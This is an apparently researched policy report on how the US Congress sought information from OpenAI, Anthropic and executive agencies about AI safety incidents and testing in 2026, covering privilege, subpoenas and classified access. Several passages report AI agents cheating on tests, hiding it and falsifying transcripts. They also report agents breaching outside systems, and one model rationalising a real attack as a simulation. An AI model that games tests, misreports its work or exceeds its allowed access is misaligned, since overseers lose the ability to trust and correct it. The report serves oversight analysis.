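Anthropic's reply contained some substantive information. Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, beginning on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It also described how one model, Mythos 5, correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour, and that it had run follow-up experiments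 on what the models believed.

According to Casar (2026), Anthropic shared very little of those experiments' results and did not fully answer most of the 17 questions. It did not say how often its internal models had exceeded their limits, which period or models the 141,006 runs covered, or how close one model had come to obtaining real money when it tried to do so during a test.

OpenAI relied more on existing material in its reply, referring the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, METR's review and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, a software company. In a footnote, it mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. In his second letter to OpenAI, Casar complained that OpenAI and METR had described the agents' instructions and scoring in their reports but had not released them. He also said OpenAI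 had not named any government agency it had shared information with, or confirmed or denied reports that monitoring was disconnected during earlier tests.

Casar was right that the replies were incomplete, but some of his demands were more reasonable than others. Both letters asked for a guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no company could honestly give. Publishing complete logs could expose other people's data and help someone repeat an attack. But a company could say in a few lines how many unauthorised actions occurred in a year, how it classified a model's risk, and whether it told law enforcement, without revealing a security flaw or a training method. Neither company appears to have given a public reason for leaving out the number of unauthorised actions.

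### Hawley's investigation

Hawley was in a stronger position because he chaired a subcommittee and had opened a formal investigation. MeriTalk (2026) reported that he asked OpenAI for a timestamped timeline and an explanation of why testing continued after the early warnings. He also asked for an account of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, according to Mother Jones.

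OpenAI answered in the press. A spokesperson told Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, that the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report. The company gave AP the same response to Hawley's letter and to Van Hollen's. Mother Jones predicted that OpenAI was unlikely to comply with Hawley, pointing to its late reply to Casar. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

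That same week, OpenAI said it wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements. A company can sincerely support a future law and still resist questions about its past conduct, particularly when regulators and private lawyers will read the answers.

Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, one day before the documents were due. He said he had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. That was short notice for a chief executive. OpenAI could presumably have offered another witness, but there is no report that it did.

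Five outside witnesses testified under oath. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told the subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter could reliably describe what the agents did because METR's team had read their transcripts, but he could not answer Hawley's main question, about what OpenAI's staff knew, because the review had not covered it.

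The ranking member, Democrat Andy Kim, worried that companies may never report many such incidents, so policymakers do not know how common they are. He also said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. Given his position, it is unlikely that the minority blocked a subpoena.

By 4 December, after the 1 October deadline had passed, OpenAI had not publicly replied to the 16 questions, and no subpoena to enforce them had been reported. OpenAI may have sent the subcommittee documents privately, as companies often do in investigations, and Hawley may have kept them confidential, but neither side has said so.

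### Other requests to developers

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on the same day as Hawley. By then researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked in his letter (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026) how OpenAI had failed to notice the posts. He also asked why the company had not disclosed them, since the researchers thought it had known about the site by June.

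Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information they requested for the outside review, and whether the two groups had seen the relevant logs for the whole period. These questions seem particularly useful because OpenAI had cited the review in its reply to Casar. A committee needs to know who set a review's limits before accepting it in place of the records.

Van Hollen asked OpenAI to open its information to federal cybersecurity agencies rather than to Congress. Those agencies have specialists who could probably use it better than a senator's office could. Congress would then have to get the findings from the executive branch, which has its own reasons to withhold them.

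Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked five companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their models' weights, and for a description of their defences. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies did not immediately comment. They have a better case for secrecy here than on most of the other requests, since a detailed description of their defences would help a thief, but they could still give that description to a committee in a closed session.

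### The companies' case

OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly say they have already disclosed a great deal. Most of the pointed questions in these letters rest on facts the companies published themselves. Hawley's charge that it was reckless to continue the tests relies on evidence from OpenAI's own report (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records, and nobody outside the company seems to have known it was responsible. If each voluntary disclosure brings a subpoena threat and a lawsuit, companies may search less thoroughly next time.

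OpenAI also gave the outside reviewers METR and Redwood six days of supervised access, and Anthropic committed to an independent review by METR. Specialists who read transcripts on a company's premises can check the company's account without taking credentials or private files out of the building. For most questions about what the agents did, this is probably more informative than sending the files to a congressional office.

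The security argument is strongest against Casar's request, because he wanted the logs published. It is much weaker against Hawley, who asked for records to be given to a subcommittee, which need not publish them. OpenAI has already let METR's team read transcripts, so it would struggle to argue that nobody outside the company can safely see them. Its better argument is that courts can't make Congress return documents.

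### What a committee could check

The replies to Casar were narrative answers, in which a company describes events in its own words. Raw records are those made at the time, such as transcripts, network logs, alerts and staff messages. The kind a committee needs depends on what it is trying to find out.

OpenAI's report says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but that staff did not understand the implications. A committee could compare these dates with those in METR's and Hugging Face's accounts. To find out what staff understood, it would need the messages the team wrote in May and the advice the team received. Agent transcripts would be little help, since they record what the agents did and not what managers were told. Hawley's request for internal communications was therefore better suited than Casar's demand for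 logs to establishing what OpenAI knew and when.

A committee would find it harder to establish whether a company has found all its incidents. Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 runs. If its review missed three more, each in a single run, a committee that read a random sample of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of finding any of them. It would have to read about 29,000 runs to have an even chance. It would do better to ask how Anthropic searched and then repeat the search with a different method. Checking network logs of the test environments would be a good one, and Casar asked in his second letter whether anyone had kept them. Those logs would show an unexpected connection to the outside world even if the transcript did not look suspicious.

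Casar also argued that outsiders could not evaluate Anthropic's claim about its safeguards while the company withheld the logs. This is true, but the logs alone would not be enough, because the models ran without the safeguards. Someone would have to apply the safeguards to the recorded runs, or repeat the tests with them switched on, and that requires the company's cooperation or access to its systems.

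A committee would have a similar problem establishing what the models believed. A complete transcript would let it confirm that Anthropic had quoted Mythos 5 accurately and in context, but not that the quoted reasoning caused the behaviour. For that, the committee would need the results of the follow-up experiments, with enough detail for an outside specialist to judge their design.

Raw records can also be wrong. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, so a careful investigator would check the transcripts against records the agents could not alter, such as those Hugging Face kept.

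Narrative answers are still useful. They are short enough for members to read, and they help staff decide which records to request. For example, OpenAI's footnote about May and June gave Casar something specific to pursue. Narrative answers also commit the company to a version of events. A wilfully false answer to Hawley's subcommittee could be a crime, though a false answer to Casar probably would not be.

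### The number that California obtained

Casar, Blumenthal and Hawley all asked OpenAI, in slightly different terms, how many times its agents had got out of control. No answer to any of them is public. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company on 30 September, and a spokesperson said OpenAI looked forward to providing information. When the state sued in November, its complaint alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to investigators.

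The complaint is untested, and the figure may have come from somewhere other than the subpoena. OpenAI may also have counted differently from how the members of Congress asked. Even so, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI gave more to the investigator who could compel it. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, also sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

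A committee chair's authority seems to help Congress get information even without a subpoena. Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere all briefed two House committee chairs who were investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). However, those companies were explaining a business decision, not an incident that could lead to prosecution.

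Congress can also obtain some evidence without asking a developer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reported that all four produced plans for attacks in the United States. The companies mostly replied that they were continuing to improve their safeguards. Tests like these work only on products that anyone can use, so the GAO could not have tested the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack this way.

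Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. The committee, which includes Hawley's subcommittee, can issue a subpoena by majority vote. With a Democratic majority, she could subpoena answers to Hawley's 16 questions.

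## What can the executive branch keep from Congress?

A subpoena from Hassan's committee would have less force against the Commerce Department than against OpenAI. A company that refuses risks prosecution and bad publicity, but an official who refuses on the president's instructions is unlikely to be prosecuted, because the Justice Department answers to the same president. The administration's legal grounds for keeping AI test results from a committee look fairly weak, but it could probably delay releasing them for a year or two. It didn't have to in 2026, because members who wanted to know about AI testing wrote letters, and no public report shows a committee following up with a subpoena.

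### Executive privilege

Executive privilege is the president's claimed right to withhold certain executive branch communications from Congress and the courts. The Constitution does not mention it. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), reasoning that presidents need candid advice and that advisers will hold back if they expect their words to become public. The Court also said the privilege has limits and ordered President Nixon to give White House tapes to a prosecutor. It did not decide how the privilege applies to demands from Congress.

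The stronger form, the *presidential communications privilege*, covers the president's communications with close advisers. A 1997 appeals court ruling, *In re Sealed Case*, extended it to papers those advisers write or gather to advise the president. It protects whole documents, including the facts in them, and Congress needs a strong reason to overcome it. In 1974 the same appeals court refused to make Nixon give his tapes to the Senate's Watergate committee because the committee had not shown that the tapes were "demonstrably critical" to its work.

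The *deliberative process privilege* applies across the executive branch but is easier to overcome. It protects the opinions and advice officials exchange before making a decision. It generally does not protect facts or final policies, and courts tend to reject it when the documents may reveal official misconduct. If CAISI found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks, and an official recommended asking the developer to delay the release, the privilege would probably cover the recommendation but not the test result.

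Under a practice dating from a 1982 directive by President Reagan, only the president formally claims executive privilege against Congress. Agencies more often delay, send heavily redacted pages or mention "confidentiality interests". A committee can therefore wait months without receiving a formal claim it could challenge.

### Accommodation

Most disputes end in accommodation, in which Congress and the holder of the information negotiate what the holder will share and how. Courts encourage these negotiations. In the 1970s, a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for FBI letters requesting wiretaps. The company was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it on national security grounds. In *United States v. AT&T* (1977), the appeals court did not rule for either side. It said the Constitution requires each branch to seek a compromise that respects the other's needs, and it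 encouraged a deal over a sample of the documents. The executive branch could bring a similar lawsuit if a committee subpoenaed an AI developer for its copies of the government's test results, even if the developer was willing to hand them over.

A dispute over an FBI form in 2023 shows how the threat of contempt can speed up the bargaining. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, subpoenaed a form recording an informant's allegation that Joe Biden had taken a bribe as vice president. The FBI refused, to protect its sources. While Comer prepared a contempt vote against the FBI's director, the bureau showed him and the committee's top Democrat a redacted copy in a secure room, then offered to show it to the whole committee. Comer cancelled the vote about five weeks after issuing the subpoena.

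The committee's members could read the form but not keep it. The informant later pleaded guilty to charges over inventing the story, so the allegation was false even though the form was authentic. A committee that wins access to AI test records could make the same mistake by treating a raw record as a finding.

### What the courts have settled

The leading Supreme Court case on a congressional demand for a president's records is *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), in which House committees had subpoenaed Trump's accountants and banks for his personal financial records. Trump's lawyers wanted the Court to apply the demanding standard from the Watergate tapes case. The House argued that any legislative purpose was enough. The Court rejected both positions and told lower courts to consider four things:

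- whether Congress needs the president's papers or could get the information elsewhere
- whether the subpoena is broader than necessary
- how well Congress has explained its legislative purpose
- how much the subpoena burdens the president

These records were private and Trump did not claim executive privilege over them, so the Court did not decide how the test applies to official papers. The four considerations would probably matter little if Congress demanded CAISI's test results, because those are not presidential papers. They would matter a great deal if a committee subpoenaed an AI company for the president's own conversations with its chatbot.

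In 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, the former White House lawyer, to testify. The White House claimed that Congress cannot compel a president's close advisers to testify at all, but a trial judge rejected the claim. In August 2020 the full appeals court held that the House suffers the kind of injury that allows it to sue. That ruling still stands, but courts have not resolved whether the House also needs a statute authorizing the suit. No appeals court has ruled on the immunity claim, so a White House adviser on AI could raise it again.

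Both cases outlasted the Congress that started them. McGahn answered questions in private in June 2021, more than two years after the subpoena and months after Trump left office. The parties to *Mazars* settled in September 2022, more than three years after the first subpoena.

### Why contempt is weak against officials

The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute criminal contempt of Congress, and it has maintained since 1984 that prosecutors need not charge an official who withheld material because the president claimed privilege. Administrations of both parties have relied on this position. The department did not prosecute any of the three attorneys general the House held in contempt: Eric Holder in 2012 over a gun-trafficking operation, William Barr in 2019 over the census, and Merrick Garland in 2024 over a recording of an interview with President Biden.

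An official can lose protection from prosecution when a new president takes office. Under President Biden, the Justice Department prosecuted two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, and juries convicted both. Prosecutors have five years to bring a contempt charge, so an official who defied a committee in 2027 could still face one from the administration that takes office in January 2029. A formal privilege claim would make prosecution much less likely, and a pardon would prevent it.

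Civil enforcement is also harder. The statute that the Senate used against Backpage excludes officials who refuse on behalf of the executive branch. A Senate committee seeking CAISI's records would therefore have no clearer right to sue than a House committee.

### Other levers

Congress has several ways to put pressure on an agency without going through a prosecutor or a judge.

| Lever | Who can use it | How it works | Main weakness |
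|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Both chambers, by law | A statute requires an agency to send Congress information by a set date | The president can veto the bill, and agencies miss deadlines |
| Spending condition | Both chambers, by law | Congress holds back money until the agency delivers the information | Cutting a small testing unit's budget also cuts its testing |
| Hold on a nominee | Any senator | The senator refuses to agree to a quick confirmation vote until the agency delivers | The majority can still force a vote, and since 2025 it can confirm many nominees at once |
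| Resolution of inquiry | Any House member | The House requests facts from the president or directs a department head to supply them; if the committee does not act within 14 legislative days, the sponsor can seek a floor vote | The majority can vote it down or suspend the deadline, and it is not legally binding |
| Inspector general | Any member can ask | An agency's internal watchdog examines its records and reports to Congress | The inspector general chooses what to review, and presidents have removed inspectors general |
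| Seven member rule | Any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of the Senate Homeland Security Committee | 5 U.S.C. 2954 requires an agency to give them information within the committee's jurisdiction | Courts have not settled whether members can enforce it |

Spending conditions work best when they inconvenience the person responsible. In December 2025, a Republican Congress withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until his department delivered, among other things, unedited videos of strikes on boats. A similar condition would make more sense on the commerce secretary's office than on CAISI.

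A senator can also use a hold to press an agency to release a technical report. In April 2025, Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, blocked the nominee to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) because the agency would not publish an unclassified report on the security of phone networks. In July, CISA said it intended to release the report.

The seven-member rule should be the minority's best tool, because using it doesn't require a vote or the chair's approval. House Democrats invoked it in 2017 to seek records about the lease on Trump's hotel in Washington, and an appeals court ruled in 2020 that they could sue. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case in 2023, but the members dropped it, and the Court vacated the appeals court's ruling. In July 2025, Senate Democrats used the Senate's five-member version to demand the Justice Department's files on the sex offender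 Jeffrey Epstein, without success. Democrats do not appear to have used the rule to request AI testing records in 2026.

Winning over a few members of the majority worked better in the Epstein case. In July 2025, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee forced a surprise subcommittee vote to subpoena the Justice Department, and enough Republicans joined them for it to pass, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats needed a new approach on a key House committee* (2025). The department sent more than 33,000 documents, which the ranking member, Robert Garcia, said were mostly public already. Democrats and a handful of Republicans then came close to forcing a House vote on a bill to compel release. Trump, who had long resisted the bill, urged Republicans to back it and signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robert Garcia leads Democrats’ strategy on Epstein probe, to GOP’s dismay*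 (2025). The department still missed the law's 30-day deadline for releasing everything.

AI test results are unlikely to anger the public that much. But several Republicans have wanted more government attention to AI risks, so a similar coalition is at least conceivable.

### The June order and the testing framework

The executive branch's newest safety evidence comes from an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. TNW reported that the plan had shrunk from a mandatory 90-day review to a voluntary 30-day one. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

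*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to lead work on the testing framework and on a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would use that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump specified that the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

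The order provides for nondisclosure terms to protect companies but does not require any reporting to Congress. It also gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. Some of the most important results will therefore probably be at the NSA, where Congress would have to deal with classification as well as privilege.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed gaps in the plan: developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. It suggested that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing by law.

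The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Fortune (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft and sent edits. Officials briefed invited companies privately on 4 August. In September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. Neither the administration nor a developer has to publish the results or reveal that a review took place. By early December, the administration had still not published the framework.

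### The case for secrecy and the case against

The White House has not publicly explained the secrecy. It did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, and CBS News also got no explanation. The order suggests a reasonable case for secrecy. If the government published its threshold for dangerous cyber capability, hostile states would learn which skills worry US agencies, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. If the results spread widely, some developers might stop volunteering their unreleased models, and the government would know less about what those models can do.

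These are good reasons to protect the benchmark and the results for particular models, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules of the process, such as who reviews a model, under what legal authority, and what a company can do if it disagrees. The administration may once have agreed, since Semafor reported that officials told AI companies in August that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

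Critics include groups that rarely agree. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked in September for the framework to be released. In their letter, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped lead, the organisations warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained to Semafor of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer objects to heavy regulation and other critics want more of it, but both need to see the rules to assess them.

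The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to government records. A congressional committee would have a stronger claim, because the Act's exemptions do not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress.

Neither form of executive privilege fits the finished framework well, because it is a final policy rather than advice about one. Three agencies led the work, so a committee could ask the Treasury for a copy and avoid a dispute over White House files. The companies' edits to the draft also look hard to protect. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat a department's exchanges with Indian tribes as internal deliberations because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. The case concerned public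 access, but a committee could make the same argument. The administration's better defence would be that parts of the framework are classified, though that would affect how members read it more than whether they can read it at all.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI is the part of the executive branch most likely to have detailed results on many companies' models. Its independence has always depended on custom. The president appoints the secretary of the department it belongs to, and it stopped publishing its assessments when officials told it to. ABC News reported in November that it had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

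Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI officials now answer informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about this. Some people think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money, which is plausible for such a small unit, but officials could still soften an inconvenient finding. Congress could check for this by comparing the testers' drafts with the final versions. The administration would probably claim the deliberative process privilege over the drafts, and a committee would have a better chance of overcoming that claim if it already had some evidence of interference.

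The arrangement could also strengthen the administration's legal position. If a White House adviser asks the centre for a memo to use in advising the president, the presidential communications privilege may cover all of it, including the test scores. The centre's own working records should be easier for Congress to get. In *Judicial Watch v. Department of Justice* (2004), the appeals court refused to apply that privilege to agency papers that never reached the president's office. A committee would therefore do better to request test results from Commerce than to request the centre's correspondence with the White House.

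The same problem arises with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate AI policy ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton would lead it. Clayton must by law keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities because he is director of national intelligence, but as the president's adviser on AI, he might claim that Congress cannot compel him to testify. How much Congress learns could depend on whether a given record came from his work as director or as adviser.

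Some safety evidence may not be in the government's files. In September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). ABC News reported that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. If nobody in government collects the audits, Congress cannot get them by subpoenaing the government.

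### The Federal Trade Commission's files

Congress could also get company records through the Federal Trade Commission, which sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The commission's governing law keeps such material from the public but expressly allows the commission to share it with congressional committees if it notifies the company. In *FTC v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1980), an appeals court refused to stop the commission from giving companies' trade secrets to Congress.

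A committee that used this route would not have to fight the developer in court, but it would have to wait for the companies to comply with the commission and would get only what the commission had asked for. The commission might also refuse to share its files while its investigation is open. Agencies regularly resist this, sometimes with good reason, because a leak could warn a company what investigators suspect. A committee could reasonably begin by asking for the text of the demands and a list of what each company has delivered.

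### What members asked the White House

Democrats mostly asked the administration to explain itself. On 3 August five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six officials, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). The senators asked what standards and legal powers the administration uses to restrict AI models, who decides, and how a company can appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

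An episode in June gave the senators good reason to ask. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June after private negotiations. According to the senators, the department cited an undisclosed security concern that people later described as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. Congress had delegated the export-control powers to the executive, so it is hard to argue that Congress has no legitimate interest in how they are used.

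*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked officials in early October about the industry's influence on the framework. No public reply to either letter is known.

Republicans more often offered support and advice. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana praised the administration's handling of AI security threats in May (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). In June he asked officials to consider the risk of self-improving AI when they test models (Bloomberg Government, *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says*, 2026). Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the administration to support more research by the testing centre in the same month that officials told the centre to stop publishing. A letter from the Office of Representative Latta,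 an Ohio Republican, called for "clear, consistent criteria" on who gets access to advanced models, which is close to what the Democratic senators wanted.

On 24 September Todd Young, another Indiana Republican, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio for formal talks between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). The talks might leave the executive branch better informed, but they would not by themselves give Congress any information. No public reply to Young is known either.

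At the end of October, Garcia and Jamie Raskin, the ranking members of the House Oversight and Judiciary committees, turned to the president's own use of AI. Trump had reportedly spent hours with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok at a meeting in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president. US forces captured him weeks later, but nothing has emerged to show that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). The two Democrats argued that such conversations are presidential records and asked the White House to preserve them. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reported that they also requested a closed briefing by 11 November on security safeguards, vendor contracts and past incidents. An unnamed White House official told Politico that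 the administration preserves all the records the law requires. There is no public account of a briefing.

The executive branch can ignore letters like these because it generally treats only committees and their chairs as acting for Congress. Democrats took the same position when they held the White House. In December 2022, days before Republicans took over the House, a lawyer for President Biden told the incoming chairs, Comer and Jim Jordan, that they would have to resend their requests in the new Congress, according to CNN's *White House tells GOP chairmen they'll have to restart oversight requests* (2022). The Independent's *White House tells top House Republicans to hold their horses* reported his argument that the duty of accommodation did not apply to requests from members who were not yet chairs. Democrats can expect to hear this argument in January 2027 about their 2026 requests,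 and their new chairs can answer it by reissuing the letters on the first day.

### The warning to Garcia

Trump's White House went further than Biden's after the November elections. On 9 November its top lawyer, Will Scharf, wrote to Garcia, who is in line to chair the Oversight Committee. Scharf argued that Congress must identify a legitimate purpose for its investigations, and that a process designed only to abuse or frighten people "may cross the line into blatant criminality", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House warns of criminal inquiries into House Democrats who investigate Trump* (2026). He added that unlawful subpoenas might warrant further investigation. As evidence of bad intent, he cited a Democrat's remark about handing out subpoenas like candy and Garcia's election-night post, "LAWYER UP". Ya Libnan's *White House warns Democrats that investigating Trump admin.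 could be criminal* (2026) reported that two days before the letter, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to look into Democrats for threatening people with impeachment and other punishment.

Garcia replied that Congress's authority comes from the Constitution and not from the White House's permission, and that the committee would not be deterred.

Scharf is right that Congress needs a legislative purpose, and some of the Democrats' remarks were careless. But courts decline to examine legislators' motives, and the Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for legislative acts, which include issuing subpoenas. The clause does not cover social media posts, but the First Amendment protects most of them. A prosecution over a subpoena for AI test results would therefore probably fail, though an investigation could still be expensive and unpleasant for the members and staff.

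The Biden White House also attacked an investigation's motives. In a 2023 letter, it accused Comer and Jordan of "Congressional harassment of the President" and asked them to withdraw a subpoena, according to CNN's *White House tees up a fight with GOP* (2023). Biden's lawyer disputed the committees' authority in the letter but did not threaten their members with criminal investigation.

Scharf was responding to planned inquiries into alleged corruption, and he may not object as strongly to a request for CAISSI's results. The first test could come from the Nvidia affair. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, has promised to investigate the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick. Senator Andy Kim wants Lutnick to testify under oath, and Republican Senator John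 Curtis has asked which officials influenced the Nvidia board's decision to reinstate Huang as chief executive. Lutnick's department also runs CAISSI, so if he testifies to a committee about chips, its members could also ask him why the centre stopped publishing.

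## Who in Congress may see classified evidence?

Any member of Congress may in principle read classified information, but the executive branch largely decides which members see a given record, and it usually limits sensitive records to a few committees. A member who reads a classified test result can rarely repeat it in public. For AI, these limits matter most at the NSA, which runs the classified testing process set up in June 2026. In September, Senator Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing on AI for all 100 senators. By early December, there was no public report of it taking place.

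### Three steps to reading a classified record

To see classified evidence, a person must first be eligible. Executive branch employees need a security clearance, which requires an investigation of their finances, foreign contacts and criminal records. Members of Congress don't need one, because their election entitles them to hold the office and do its work. House members must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House allows. The Senate doesn't require such an oath of all its members, but its rules permit it to expel a senator who leaks its confidential business.

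Congressional staff need clearances, and few have the highest ones. Since 2021, each senator has been allowed to have one personal aide cleared for the most closely held intelligence. Personal aides in the House have generally been limited to a lower level. The aide who understands AI best may not have the necessary clearance, so a member may have to read a technical report without that aide's help.

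A reader must also have a "need to know", which means the agency that holds the record has decided that he or she needs it for work. For members of Congress, that decision usually depends on their committees. Committees also withhold records from other members. In 2013 the House Intelligence Committee refused to show documents about NSA surveillance to Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat who was not on the committee but would have to vote on the programmes.

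Anyone in Congress who reads classified evidence has to do so in a secure room, with any phone left outside. Notes on classified material normally stay in a safe there. These rules work reasonably well for a ten-page intelligence report but would work badly for agent transcripts that run to millions of tokens, which METR's researchers could only get through with the help of AI. To review classified transcripts the same way, a committee would need a secure computer system with a capable AI model on it, and probably permission to load the files from the company or agency that holds them.

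Executive branch lawyers say the president has final authority over access to classified information. They rely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court traced the president's control of national security information to the Constitution. But the case was about a shipyard worker's security clearance, and the Court left room for Congress to legislate otherwise.

Limits on the president's power to classify also help Congress oversee AI companies. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Tests that a developer runs for its own purposes normally don't qualify. The main exception is nuclear weapons design information, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who generates it. If a model produced real information of this kind in a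 company's private test, the transcript could be restricted as soon as it was created.

### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

Under 50 U.S.C. 3091, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, without waiting for a request. (The wording goes back to the 1946 law on atomic energy, which gave the same right to a joint committee of both chambers.) Section 3092 extends the duty to the heads of all agencies involved in intelligence and requires them to hand over material that either committee requests. Together, the two committees have fewer than 50 of the 535 members of Congress.

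Agencies have some leeway because they must comply only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. But section 3091 prevents them from arguing that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. The statute has no penalty for an agency that discloses too little, so the committees mostly enforce it through budgets and confirmations.

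Section 3093 covers covert action, meaning attempts to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's role. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action to the "Gang of Eight": the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

A safety test of a commercial model is not a covert action, so this exception should not apply to it. But presidents have limited briefings to such small groups more often than the statute seems to allow. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a handful of congressional leaders about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, which was intelligence collection. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting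 staff. A senator would face much the same difficulty if an NSA official described a model's benchmark results and the senator could not discuss them with staff.

### Is testing an AI model an intelligence activity?

The intelligence committees' right to hear about AI tests depends on what counts as an "intelligence activity". The statute does not fully define the term, specifying only that it includes covert action and financial intelligence. S. Res. 400, the 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee, has a longer definition centred on information about foreign countries, countering foreign spying, and work in support of either.

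The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the committees some basis for claiming access, because it has the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decide which models are "covered". An administration lawyer could reply that the NSA also protects sensitive government networks, and that measuring an American company's model is part of that work rather than spying.

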